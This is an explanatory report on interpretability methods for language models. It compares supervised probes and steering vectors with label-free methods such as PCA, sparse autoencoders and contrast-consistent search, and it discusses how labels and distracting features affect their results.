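# When label-free interpretability methods beat supervised ones

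## Background: reading and editing a model's activations

Interpretability is the study of how a neural network arrives at its output. Much interpretability work on large language models concerns activations, the numbers a model computes on the way from an input text to a prediction. Researchers search these numbers for traces of a concept, such as positive sentiment, and alter them to see whether the model's behaviour changes. Supervised methods start from examples that someone has labelled as having or lacking the concept. Label-free methods find structure in unlabelled activations, and a person works out afterwards what the structure corresponds to. Supervised methods usually work better when the concept is known and the labels are good. The exceptions matter because labels cost money, are sometimes wrong, and don't exist for behaviours nobody has thought of.

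### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and it generates text by adding one token at a time. Nearly all current models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this design step by step. The model first replaces each token with a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each with two parts. An attention block brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward block transforms the vector at each position separately. Each part adds its output to the vector, and this running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at the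 last position into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the model converts these scores into probabilities.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies a model with 32 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide. A text of 100 tokens therefore yields 3,200 vectors, one per token per layer, or about 13 million numbers. Each vector is an activation, written *h* in the formulas below. Because all layers add to the same stream, anything a researcher adds to it at one layer reaches every later layer.

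### Concepts as directions

A direction is a vector whose length doesn't matter, so researchers usually scale it to length 1. The dot product *h·d* = *h*₁*d*₁ + *h*₂*d*₂ + … measures how far an activation *h* lies along a direction *d*. According to the linear representation hypothesis, concepts correspond to directions, and the more strongly a concept is present, the further the activation lies along its direction. One activation can thus represent many concepts. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an activation for the Matterhorn that lies far along separate directions for tallness, symmetry, pyramid and peak.

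In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every feature a network uses is a linear direction, from a weak version, in which some features are. The strong version has clear counterexamples. GPT2-small and Mistral 7B, for instance, represent the days of the week on a circle, which takes two dimensions. The weak version is close to irrefutable, because any counterexample can be counted among the features that aren't linear. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim of linear representation tied to a particular model, layer, feature and dataset.

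One of their cases, a model trained on records of the board game Othello, shows how results can depend on the choice of labels. Linear classifiers trained to tell from its activations whether a piece was black or white reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while classifiers trained to separate the current player's pieces from the opponent's reached 99%. The model represented the board linearly, but it encoded pieces relative to the current player rather than by color.

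A successful classifier shows that an activation contains information about a concept, but the later layers may not use that information. To find out whether they do, a researcher has to change the activation and see whether the output changes.

### Finding a direction

The standard supervised tool is the linear probe, a linear classifier trained on activations. A researcher collects texts with the concept (label *y* = 1) and without it (*y* = 0), runs the model on them and stores the activations. The probe converts each activation into a probability,

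*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*w·h*)),

and training adjusts the vector *w* until the average of the loss

−[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

is as small as possible. The loss is near zero when *p* is close to the correct label and grows without limit as the probe becomes confidently wrong. The fitted *w* is the probe's direction. Many versions add a constant to *w·h*, which shifts the threshold and leaves the direction's meaning alone.

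Difference in means needs the same labels but no training:

*w* = (mean of *h* over positive examples) − (mean of *h* over negative examples).

Difference in means sets *w* to the vector from the mean of the negative activations to the mean of the positive ones. If the positive activations average (3, 2) and the negative ones (1, 2), then *w* = (2, 0). A probe finds the direction that separates the classes with the smallest loss. The two directions can differ when the classes form stretched or tilted clouds of points.

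Principal component analysis (PCA) uses no labels. It takes a set of activations, subtracts their average, and finds the direction along which the centered activations spread out most. That direction is the first principal component. The second is the direction of greatest spread at right angles to the first, and so on. Whether a component corresponds to a concept of interest depends on what varies in the data.

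These methods find nearly the same direction when the problem is easy. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, put positive and negative adjectives into a film review template and looked for a sentiment direction in the first layer of GPT2-small. They compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same orientation and 0 for a right angle. Difference in means had a similarity of 0.99 with the probe and 0.95 with PCA, while a random direction scored about 0.01 against any of them. They then took words from ordinary web text that lay at the far ends of each direction and had GPT-4 judge their sentiment. The probe's direction classified these words with 89% accuracy, PCA's with 81% and difference in means with 80%. PCA, the label-free method, therefore did about as well as one of the two supervised methods, but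 the template had made its task easy because the reviews varied in little besides sentiment.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces thousands or millions of directions at once, also without labels. It is a small network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activations. Its encoder converts an activation into a list of non-negative numbers *z*, and its decoder converts the list back into an approximation *ĥ* of the activation:

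*z* = ReLU(*W*enc *h* + *b*enc)

*ĥ* = *W*dec *z* + *b*dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training sets the matrices *W* and the constants *b*. Each entry of *z* is a latent. Each latent has its own direction, a column of *W*dec, so that *ĥ* is (apart from a constant) a sum of directions weighted by how active their latents are. Training minimises

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + …).

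The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on latent activity, weighted by λ. The penalty makes the latents "sparse", meaning that only a few are active on any one token. Some SAEs penalise the number of active latents rather than the sum of their activations.

The full set of latents is called the dictionary, and it normally has more latents than the activation has dimensions. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) split activations of 512 numbers from a one-layer model into 4,096 latents. Their reason was the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions because few concepts occur together. For example, a plane has room for only two directions at right angles, but it can hold three directions at 120 degrees to each other, one for each of three concepts. If just one concept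 is present, the activation has a dot product of 1 with that concept's direction and −0.5 with each of the others, and ReLU turns the −0.5 into 0. Two numbers can then represent three concepts, although if two concepts are present at once, each appears at half strength. To recover the concepts, an SAE needs more directions than dimensions. It also needs sparsity, because otherwise the same activation would have infinitely many decompositions.

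In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, using dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token. One latent responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the SAE had been trained only on text. The researchers worked out what the latent stood for without labelled examples, by looking at the passages that activated it most. However, a given concept may not have a latent. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained, and in the largest SAE roughly 65% of the latents stayed inactive over a sample of ten million tokens.

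### Editing activations

Steering means changing a model's output by editing its activations while it runs. Three edits are common, and a two-dimensional example can illustrate them. In this example, the activation is *h* = (2, 1) and the direction is *d* = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The dot product *h·d* is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, so the activation has a component of 2 along *d*.

The simplest edit adds a multiple of the direction, giving *h* + α*d*. With α = 3, the result is (2 + 1.8, 1 + 2.4) = (3.8, 3.4), which lies 5 units along *d*. Tigges and colleagues started with an enthusiastic film review and added increasingly negative multiples of their sentiment direction. The continuations became steadily more negative and stayed mostly coherent.

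Projecting a direction out removes the activation's component along it: *h* − (*h·d*)*d* = (2 − 1.2, 1 − 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6). The dot product with *d* is now 0, and the part of the activation perpendicular to *d* is unchanged. When Tigges and colleagues ablated the sentiment direction this way, a model classifying real film reviews lost 76% of its accuracy above chance. This drop is evidence that the model uses the direction, which a probe alone could not have provided.

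Clamping sets one SAE latent to a fixed value α and leaves the others unchanged. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) describe the procedure in *Steering LLMs?*, following Templeton and colleagues. It first computes the error *e* = *h* − *ĥ*, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. It then changes the latent, decodes, and adds *e* back so that the SAE's inaccuracy doesn't alter the activation.

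Suppose two latents are active on *h* = (2, 1), each at strength 1, with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0), and the decoder's constant is zero. The reconstruction is (1.6, 0.8) and the error is (0.4, 0.2). Clamping the first latent to 4 changes the decoded vector to (3.4, 3.2), and adding the error back gives (3.8, 3.4).

This is the same vector that adding 3*d* produced, because clamping with the error term included always gives *h* + (α − *z*)*d*, where *z* is the latent's original activity and α is the value it is clamped to. Addition moves every activation by the same amount, but the shift from a clamp depends on *z*, so on a token where this latent was inactive the same clamp would have added 4*d*.

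Clamping to zero also removes less than projection does. Here it gives (1.4, 0.2), which still has a component of 1 along *d*, because clamping subtracts only the latent's activity of 1 from the dot product of 2.

### Editing weights

The alternative is to change the model's weights, the numbers in its matrices. These stay fixed from one text to the next, while activations change with every token. Full fine-tuning continues training on new examples and updates all the weights to raise the probability of the desired text. It is the most flexible edit and requires the most compute.

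Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced a cheaper variant, low-rank adaptation. It freezes an existing weight matrix *W*₀ and trains only a correction to it:

*W* = *W*₀ + *BA*.

If *W*₀ has *d* rows and *k* columns, then *B* is *d* by *r* and *A* is *r* by *k*, where *r* (the rank) is very small. *B* starts at zero, so the model's behaviour is unchanged when training begins. A square matrix of width 12,288, the width of GPT-3, has about 151 million entries, while a rank-2 correction to it has about 49,000. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough, and that LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning on several models. Both methods need examples of the desired behaviour, so they are supervised ways of controlling a model.

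### Scoring a detector, and a puzzle about labels

Most comparisons of detectors use the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the detector gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Suppose two positives score 0.9 and 0.4, and two negatives score 0.5 and 0.1. The positive scores higher in three of the four positive-negative pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

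The measure needs no threshold, so it can compare methods whose scores are on different scales, but it can make a detector of rare things look better than it is. A detector that catches 90% of positives and wrongly flags 10% of negatives looks strong, but on 10,000 texts of which 100 are positive, it flags 90 texts correctly and 990 wrongly.

A supervised method can do worse than a label-free one, even though a researcher with labels can always ignore them and run the label-free method. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on two small open models from 2024. Linear probes detected concepts far better than SAE latents did, with a mean AUROC of 0.940 against 0.695, but they steered worse, scoring 0.098 against 0.165 on a scale from 0 to 2.

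Labels give supervised methods extra information, so the best possible use of them should do at least as well as ignoring them. But a probe uses labels in one particular way, to minimise its error on the training examples. That may not help if some labels are wrong, if later texts differ from the training examples, or if the task is to control what a model writes and the labels record only what a text contains.

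## What it means for a method not to see the target

An SAE's training uses no labels, but a researcher who wants to use an SAE to make a model more honest still has to find a latent for honesty among thousands of others and decide how strongly to activate it. Both decisions usually involve examples of honest and dishonest text. The standard classification is based only on how a method finds directions. *HyperSteer* (2025), for example, divides methods for finding steering vectors into unsupervised ones, such as SAEs, and supervised ones. Templeton and colleagues made the same distinction, because researchers usually pick the target behaviour before they construct a steering vector. But a direction's score also depends on how the researcher selects it and how strongly they activate it.

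### Four stages of access

Labels can enter when a researcher builds the candidate directions, selects one of them, tunes how to apply it, or names what it represents.

Difference in means needs labelled examples at the first stage, when the method is built. PCA can run on any collection of activations, but what it finds depends on what the collection contains, and whoever assembled it may have had the target in mind. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues ran PCA only on examples that contained the concept. Using all the examples made no significant difference, but half of those contained the concept, far more than in ordinary text. Lao (2026), in *Position*, makes the same point about computer vision. An object sits in the middle of a photograph because a photographer put it there, so unlabelled images still carry human judgements. Lao wants authors to specify which components of a pipeline are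 label-free.

An SAE user can select a latent by its description or by its score on labelled examples. EasySteer (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025), a software package that includes several steering methods, lets the user describe the target and search the latents' automatic descriptions for a match. With labelled examples, the user can instead score every latent and keep the one with the highest AUROC. AxBench tried both on the same SAEs. The mean AUROC was 0.695 with latents chosen by description and 0.917 with latents chosen by labelled score, so using labels at this one stage closed nine-tenths of the gap to linear probes. The test favoured the descriptions, because Wu and colleagues took their 500 concepts from them.

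Tuning an edit means choosing its layer, strength and sign. AxBench tried 14 strengths for each steering method on every concept, and a language model graded the resulting texts, partly on how well they expressed the concept. AxBench then picked the strength that scored best on five instructions and tested it on five others. It therefore chose a strength to suit the target for SAE latents, as it did for supervised directions.

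A difference-in-means direction is trivial to name because the researcher has already sorted the examples by the concept. A person or a language model has to name a label-free direction afterwards, and a shallow name leads to a poor choice of direction. Wu and colleagues think this explains part of the SAEs' weak results, since the automatic descriptions often identified particular tokens and missed abstract concepts.

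A method is label-free at a stage if no example labeled for the target influences the decisions made there. On its own, "label-free" refers to the building stage. The later stages use different amounts of information from the labels. Choosing a sign uses one bit, choosing among 32 layers uses at most 5, and choosing among 16,000 latents uses at most about 14. Fitting a linear probe uses far more, because the labels determine how thousands of numbers are adjusted. Scoring a finished method also requires labels, but this is fine as long as the scores don't influence any of the choices.

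The table shows usual practice for eight methods, three of which this report has not yet described. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), from *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022), looks for a direction that gives opposite truth values to opposite answers to a question. Internal coherence maximization, from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), has a model label a dataset and revise the labels until they predict one another. The singular vectors of a weight change are the main directions in which further training altered a weight matrix.

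| Method | Building | Selecting | Tuning | Naming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | Marked positive and negative examples | One direction per layer, so no choice | Labels give the sign; layer and strength usually tuned for the target | Known in advance |
| PCA on positive and negative pairs | Marked pairs | First component | Labels give the sign; layer and strength usually tuned for the target | Assumed from the pairs |
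| PCA on unmarked data | No marks | Largest spread, inspection or labels | Sign needs labels or inspection | Inspection |
| Contrast-consistent search | Pairs of opposite answers, with the correct one unmarked | Lowest label-free loss | Sign often from test labels | Assumed to be truth |
| SAE latent chosen by description | No marks | Target's name | Strength usually tuned for the target | Automatic description |
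| SAE latent chosen by labelled score | No marks | Labels | Strength usually tuned for the target | Taken from the labels |
| Internal coherence maximization | The model's own labels | Most coherent set of labels | Outside labels only if used for validation | Assumed from the question |
| Singular vectors of a weight change | Weights before and after training | Largest change or inspection | Sign and strength from tests of behaviour | Inspection |

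A pipeline can be label-free in one part and supervised in another. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), for example, describes the coherence optimisation in internal coherence maximization and related methods as unsupervised, but the full training pipeline as semi-supervised.

### Hard cases

Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, describe difference in means and PCA under the heading "Unsupervised probes", although both start from positive and negative examples in their experiments. *Representation Engineering* (2023) had counted the difference between cluster means as supervised. Beaglehole and colleagues steered two models to rewrite Python programs in JavaScript and concluded that regression methods beat "unsupervised methods". But every method in that test had labelled examples, so the result shows which ways of using labels work better.

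PCA on pairs is harder to classify. Beaglehole and colleagues subtract the negative activation from the positive one in each pair, flip the sign of each difference at random, and run PCA on the results. The flips hide which member of a pair was positive, but the method needs them because PCA begins by subtracting the average. Suppose two pairs give the differences (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5), where the first number reflects the concept and the second is noise. Their average is (2, 0), which is the difference in means. Subtracting it leaves (0, 0.5) and (0, −0.5), which is all noise. Flipping the second difference to (−2, 0.5) changes the average to (0, 0.5), and subtracting this leaves (2, 0) and (−2, 0), which lie along the concept. PCA finds the concept because someone arranged for the members of every pair to differ in it. *Representation Engineering* likewise reports that pairing can help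 when the two texts differ only in the target.

AxBench tested a version with random pairs, so many pairs didn't differ in the concept. That version had a mean AUROC of 0.712, not far above plain PCA's 0.652.

PCA also does not determine the sign of its direction, because *d* and −*d* capture the same spread. EasySteer chooses the sign by projecting the positive and negative examples onto the direction and flipping it if the negatives score higher. CCS has the same problem, and Burns and colleagues used whichever sign gave the higher accuracy on the test set. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) chose the sign with the higher AUROC.

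Counting the better of a direction's two possible labellings adds little to the score of a direction that amounts to guessing. On 400 balanced questions, the size of most of Burns and colleagues' test sets, the better of two opposite sets of guesses gets about 52% right on average. The convention adds more when a direction's answers are mostly wrong, since 30% accuracy becomes 70%. This is reasonable if the question is whether a model represents truth at all, but a user without labels would not know which end of the direction meant "true". A few labels would be enough to find out. If a classifier sorts 70% of questions correctly, a majority vote over 11 labelled examples identifies the right end about 92% of the time. Burns and colleagues also outline a label-free solution that uses conjunctions of statements.

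Only some of their other choices avoided labels. They ran CCS ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss, which is computed without labels. But they also balanced the two classes in each dataset, which requires labels.

Prompts can carry knowledge of the target even if nobody has labelled a dataset. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) describes a steering vector that is the difference between the activations on "Love" and on "Hate". This is difference in means with one example per class, and the person who wrote the prompts supplied the labels. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) gives a template for asking a model to consider the amount of a concept in a text. The texts can be unlabelled, but the prompt names the concept. For CCS, Burns and colleagues also wrote prompts for each task, and those for sentiment ended in "Positive" or "Negative". Such methods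 are label-free at the building stage if nobody marks the right answers. Their users still have to know what to ask, so they can't use these methods to find concepts that nobody has thought of.

A training-free method can still use labels. *IDEEA* (2026) is training-free because it doesn't change the model's weights, but it starts from conversations labelled by whether they preserve or violate a concept.

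### Grades of supervision

Supervised methods vary as much in label quality as label-free methods do in access to labels. The strongest supervised baseline has correct labels on the same kind of text as the test. Canavan and colleagues call it a ceiling because it shows how much a method loses without supervision. Weaker baselines have only a few labels, labels for an easier or related task, or noisy human labels, whose errors a probe may learn.

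A small set of labels can be very cheap. Beaglehole and colleagues used as few as 64 labelled prompts per concept. AxBench used 144, and GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, wrote text for them at less than $0.00006 an example, or under a cent per concept. Cost is therefore a weak reason to avoid labels when a language model can write examples of the target, but a better reason when only an expert can tell whether an example is correct.

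Labels for an easier task can also help. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on true and false statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to tell malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones. When 99 or 100% of the training sequences were safe, none of the methods they trained on the command sequences themselves exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. The number probe reached 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024, but only 0.67 on the 8B version, so this kind of transfer doesn't always work.

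If only bad labels are available, a label-free method that beats a probe trained on them may be the best option. But the method would have to match the ceiling to show that good labels would not have helped.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

In *Label-Free Steering*, Vakada, Li and Ji (2026) compared two versions of a training method that differed only in the source of the labels. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from 2024, on 500 mathematics problems with reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of answers that earn a reward. One version rewarded correct answers, and the other rewarded answers that agreed with the majority of the model's own attempts, which requires no labels. They ran each version twice, once training all 7.6 billion weights and once training only a vector to add at each of 28 layers, about 100,000 numbers in total.

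| What the training changed | Accuracy without labels | Accuracy with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Added vectors only | 76.67% | 75.47% |
| All weights | 77.00% | 87.93% |

The difference in the first row is within the variation between runs. In the second row, labels added 11 points. An experiment comparing label-free vectors with labelled fine-tuning would have found the same 11-point gap, but could not have shown whether it came from the labels or from the extra weights. However, Vakada and colleagues trained and tested on the same problems, so the labelled runs used the test answers as rewards, and full fine-tuning had far more room to memorise them.

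Equal data means the same texts and, for methods that read activations, the same positions in them. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) found that steering depends strongly on which activations go into the vector. What the model was about to do at a position mattered more than whether the target appeared in the text. If a PCA direction and a difference in means come from different positions, they differ in more than their use of labels. The data can also favour one type of method. In AxBench, GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples, while the Gemma models under study wrote the ordinary negatives. A classifier that only counted words reached an AUROC of 0.914, so some of the supervised methods' success may have come from distinguishing GPT-4o-mini's text from Gemma's.

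Methods being compared often get unequal amounts of tuning. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) lists 14 settings in a steering pipeline and fixes 12 of them in its main experiments. Beaglehole and colleagues tried 30 combinations of settings for their own method, a nonlinear probe called a recursive feature machine, but 11 for linear regression and only the software's defaults for logistic regression. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) searched 120 combinations for the same kind of probe and 4 for logistic regression.

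The search also has to use examples that aren't in the test. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) cross-validates two of its method's settings, checking them on examples held back from the fit, but takes the best-scoring of eleven steering strengths. If all eleven were equally good and their measured scores varied independently with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best would look about 3 points better than it was. Neighbouring strengths give similar results, so the real bias is probably smaller, but it favours methods with erratic scores.

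Choosing a layer can also bring labels into a label-free method. AxBench fixed two layers per model in advance and used them for every method. Canavan and colleagues used the layer where CCS did best on a set of school mathematics problems, which requires labels. This choice may also put the supervised probe at a disadvantage, since its best layer could be a different one.

Compute is harder to equalise, because some methods need most of it upfront and others need it for every target. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) trains the steering strength along with the direction. This can take up to 768 extra runs in preliminary tuning but avoids a search over 14 strengths for each vector, so it breaks even at about 55 vectors. An SAE is a more extreme case, since training one takes a lot of compute for a single concept but little per concept when it covers thousands. Labelled examples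 for 16,000 concepts would also be cheap, at less than $140 by AxBench's prices. Someone would first have to list the concepts, though, and AxBench got its list from SAEs.

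## Salience: which concept an unsupervised probe finds

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) looks for a feature that tracks whether a statement is true. Burns and colleagues designed it to work without labels because people label some statements wrongly and can't check others. Without labels, a probe tends to find whichever feature is most salient, meaning the one that stands out most in the model's activations or predictions on a given dataset. For activations, a common measure of salience is variance, or how widely the activations spread along the feature's direction. Salience depends on the data as well as the model. For example, sentiment varies a lot across film reviews but hardly at all across arithmetic problems.

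### How contrast-consistent search works

CCS starts from questions with two possible answers and completes each question both ways. "Are cats mammals?" becomes a contrast pair of *x*⁺, which ends in "Yes", and *x*⁻, which ends in "No". One of the two is true, but neither is labeled. The researcher runs the model on both texts and stores the activation at the last token of each.

The two halves of the data differ most in their final word. To remove this difference, CCS normalises each half separately, subtracting the mean "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation and doing the same for "No". Suppose the first number in an activation represents the final word and the second represents truth. The "Yes" activations are then (5, 1) for true statements and (5, −1) for false ones. If true and false statements are equally common, the mean is (5, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1).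 The "No" activations, whose first number is −5, end up at the same two points, so the normalised activations differ only in truth.

A linear probe converts each normalised activation into a probability. Training adjusts the probe to minimise the average of

[*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]² + min(*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻))².

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second, the confidence loss, is small when at least one of the probabilities is near 0. For *p*(*x*⁺) = 0.9 and *p*(*x*⁻) = 0.2, the total is (0.9 − 0.8)² + 0.2² = 0.05. A probe that always outputs 0.5 has a total loss of 0.25, all from the confidence term, and one that always outputs 0 has a total loss of 1, all from the consistency term.

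To answer a question, CCS averages *p*(*x*⁺) and 1 − *p*(*x*⁻) and outputs "Yes" if the average is above 0.5. In this example the average is 0.85, so the output is "Yes". The sign of the direction is a separate choice.

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and reading comprehension. Its accuracy averaged 71.2% across five models, all from 2021 or earlier. Zero-shot prompting, which puts the question to the model and takes the more probable answer, reached 67.2% after they adjusted the threshold to make both answers equally common. A supervised probe reached 83.7%, so CCS closed about a quarter of the gap between prompting and supervised probing.

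"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested the effect of putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. On UnifiedQA, this cut the accuracy of prompting from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS, an unsupervised probe of the model's activations, went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The activations seemed to encode the truth even when the output was wrong. However, correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the model's behaviour, so the added text may have lowered accuracy because it was unusual rather than because it was misleading.

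### The argument from consistency

The case for interpreting the CCS direction as truth rests on four claims:

1. The model judges whether a statement is true and represents the result along a direction.
2. Truth is consistent, because a statement and its negation have opposite truth values.
3. Few other features in a model have this property.
4. Minimising the loss finds a direction that has it.

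Burns and colleagues acknowledge that a model able to judge a statement may not do so while reading it. Their evidence for the other claims was indirect. When they trained CCS on Amazon product reviews alone, its accuracy on other datasets averaged 71.8%, so it had found something more general than the sentiment of reviews. But PCA on the differences between the normalised halves of each pair, which ignores consistency, averaged 70.1%. They took this as evidence that truth is salient in models. It also suggests that CCS owed most of its accuracy to salience and very little to consistency.

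In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) disputed the claim that few other features are consistent. They proved that a probe can reach a loss of zero by tracking any yes-or-no feature of a question. For example, *f* could be 1 if a question has an even number of letters and 0 otherwise. If a probe has *p*(*x*⁺) = *f* and *p*(*x*⁻) = 1 − *f*, the two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are zero.

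They also proved that any probe can be turned into a probe for any feature without changing its loss. The proof replaces both probabilities with one minus their value on every question where the probe's answer differs from the feature. The pair (0.9, 0.2) becomes (0.1, 0.8), and its consistency loss is still 0.01. They first had to correct the confidence loss, which rewards probabilities near 0 but not near 1. (Because of this flaw, the best constant output is 0.4, with a loss of 0.20, rather than 0.5.) Their version squares the smallest distance from either probability to 0 or 1, which gives 0.01 for both pairs.

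These proofs concern probes that could exist. A linear probe can't detect whether the number of letters is even unless the model represents that feature with opposite signs in the two halves of each pair. The probe that training finds depends on the model, the prompt and the optimiser, so the objection also needs experimental evidence.

### Random words and other people's opinions

Farquhar and colleagues ran their main experiments on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. In one, they added "Banana" to the end of a random half of their film-review prompts and "Shed" to the rest. PCA and k-means clustering, another label-free method, then sorted the reviews by the added word, and their accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%. CCS's results varied with the random starting point, and in many of its 50 runs it identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

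A more natural distraction was the opinion of a fictional expert, Alice. Each prompt included her view of whether the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. The label-free methods predicted Alice's opinion and did poorly on the review's actual sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may only have detected whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matched the word at the end of the prompt, so the result doesn't prove that the methods found a representation of her beliefs.

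Another experiment avoided this problem by not stating Alice's opinion. The prompt gave examples in which she sorted texts by topic but refused to say "company" because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes answered as Alice would have, though these probes did relatively well on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct topic.

The added words affected the probes less on T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, and Alice's opinion had a clear effect only when the prompt repeated it several times. A supervised probe still worked well in all these experiments, so the activations contained the right answer, but another feature was more prominent.

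### Why variance matters more than consistency

"Banana" can distract CCS even though the word is the same in both halves of a pair and a consistent probe has to give the halves opposite answers. In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) explain that this can happen because a model may represent combinations of features along their own directions. Suppose that changing the label from "negative" to "positive" moves the activation by (5, 1) if "Banana" follows and by (5, −1) if "Shed" follows. Normalisation removes the average movement of (5, 0), leaving (0, 1) for the "Banana" pairs and (0, −1) for the "Shed" pairs. A probe that reads the second number is therefore consistent within every pair, but it detects the added word.

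When several directions are consistent, the confidence loss favours those with high variance. A probability close to 0 or 1 requires an activation far along the probe's direction, and activations spread further along high-variance directions. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, trained probes on Llama 2 7B with the full loss and with each part alone. On Amazon reviews, the confidence loss alone gave 94% accuracy, the full loss 93%, and the consistency loss alone 67%. On film reviews, the figures were 81%, 87% and 60%, in the same order.

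The consistency loss has the opposite weakness. If both halves of a pair lie at 0.1 along some direction, each gets a probability of about 0.525, and the consistency loss is only 0.0025 even though the probe classifies both contradictory statements the same way.

Schouten and Bloem therefore measure consistency relative to variance. If the halves of a pair lie at *a* and *b*, the measure is the sum of (*a* + *b*)² over all pairs, divided by the sum of *a*² + *b*². This ratio is 0 if the halves are always opposite and 2 if they always coincide, so the direction with both halves at 0.1 now gets the worst possible score. Finding the best direction becomes an eigenvalue problem, which has an exact solution that doesn't depend on a random starting point. Their method's accuracy was similar to that of CCS.

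The same calculation ranks all the other directions, so it can reveal competing features without labels. If one direction scores far better than the rest, the pairs probably differ in one feature. On COPA, a set of questions about plausible causes and effects, two directions stood out. Schouten and Bloem looked at the examples furthest along the best one and found that it separated pleasant events from unpleasant ones. The second-best direction predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy, while CCS had ranged from 51% to 68% over 30 runs. They needed both inspection and labels to tell which of the competing features was truth.

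Their results also include a case where consistency helps. On statements about which country a city is in, PCA reached 99% accuracy at the token for the answer but only 51% at the full stop right after it, where truth was the second principal component. CCS still reached 98 to 99% at the full stop. Salience can thus change from one token to the next, and CCS can sometimes find truth even when truth is not the direction of greatest variance.

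### Cluster normalisation

Laurito and colleagues try to remove the distraction before fitting a probe. They average the two activations in each pair. This should cancel whatever differs between the halves, including truth, and keep what the halves share, such as the word "Banana". They then cluster the pairs by these averages and normalise each group separately. In the example above, the "Banana" group has an average movement of (5, 1), and subtracting it removes the effects of both the word and the label. Truth still varies within each group, so the subtraction does not remove it.

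On Mistral 7B, an open model from 2023, this worked well for random words and less evenly for Alice's opinion:

| Probe | Random words, standard | Random words, clustered | Alice's opinion, standard | Alice's opinion, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| PCA | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Supervised probe | 0.94 | – | 0.85 | – |

The numbers are accuracies at predicting the actual sentiment. Alice's opinion affected the probes less here than in Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, since only a few of the CCS probes on Mistral tracked it. After clustering, the label-free probes were still much less accurate than the supervised one.

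Farquhar and colleagues had also pointed out that accuracy depends on the wording of the prompt, and clustering did not fix this. Laurito and colleagues asked Mistral to judge claims that included common misconceptions. CCS reached an accuracy of 0.66 with a plain prompt and 0.76 with a prompt that presented the answers as those of a careful professor. With clustering, the figures were 0.65 and 0.76. A supervised probe scored 0.81 with either prompt. No distracting feature varied between the claims, so clustering had nothing to remove. The prompt changed how prominently the model represented the truth, or perhaps whose view of the truth it represented.

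### Distractions in more realistic data

Few real datasets have a random word at the end of every text. Canavan and colleagues tested CCS, PCA, several prompting methods and a probe trained on easy labelled questions, using distractions closer to ones that occur in practice. The mathematics problems came with two solutions, one of them correct, and the task was to tell which. Canavan and colleagues then added one of three features to the data, favouring or altering a randomly chosen solution each time:

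| Added feature | What changed | Loss of accuracy for most methods |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | The prompt reported that a professor had given that solution's answer | Over 10 percentage points |
| Punctuation | The solution had extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops | Within 5 points |
| Tense | The solution was in the past or future tense | Within 2 points |

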